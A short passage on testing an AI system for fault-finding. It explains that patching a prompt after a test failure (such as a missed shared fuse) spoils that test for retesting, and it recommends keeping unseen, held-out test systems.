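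A test system also becomes less useful once the company changes the workflow to fix a failure found with it. If the AI misses the shared fuse and the company rewrites the prompt to mention shared power supplies, retesting on the same tank can no longer show whether the AI would notice a similar fault elsewhere. AI Frontiers' article warns that such patches can introduce new weaknesses and that no test will reveal every failure. The company should therefore keep some test systems that neither the engineers nor the prompt writers have seen.
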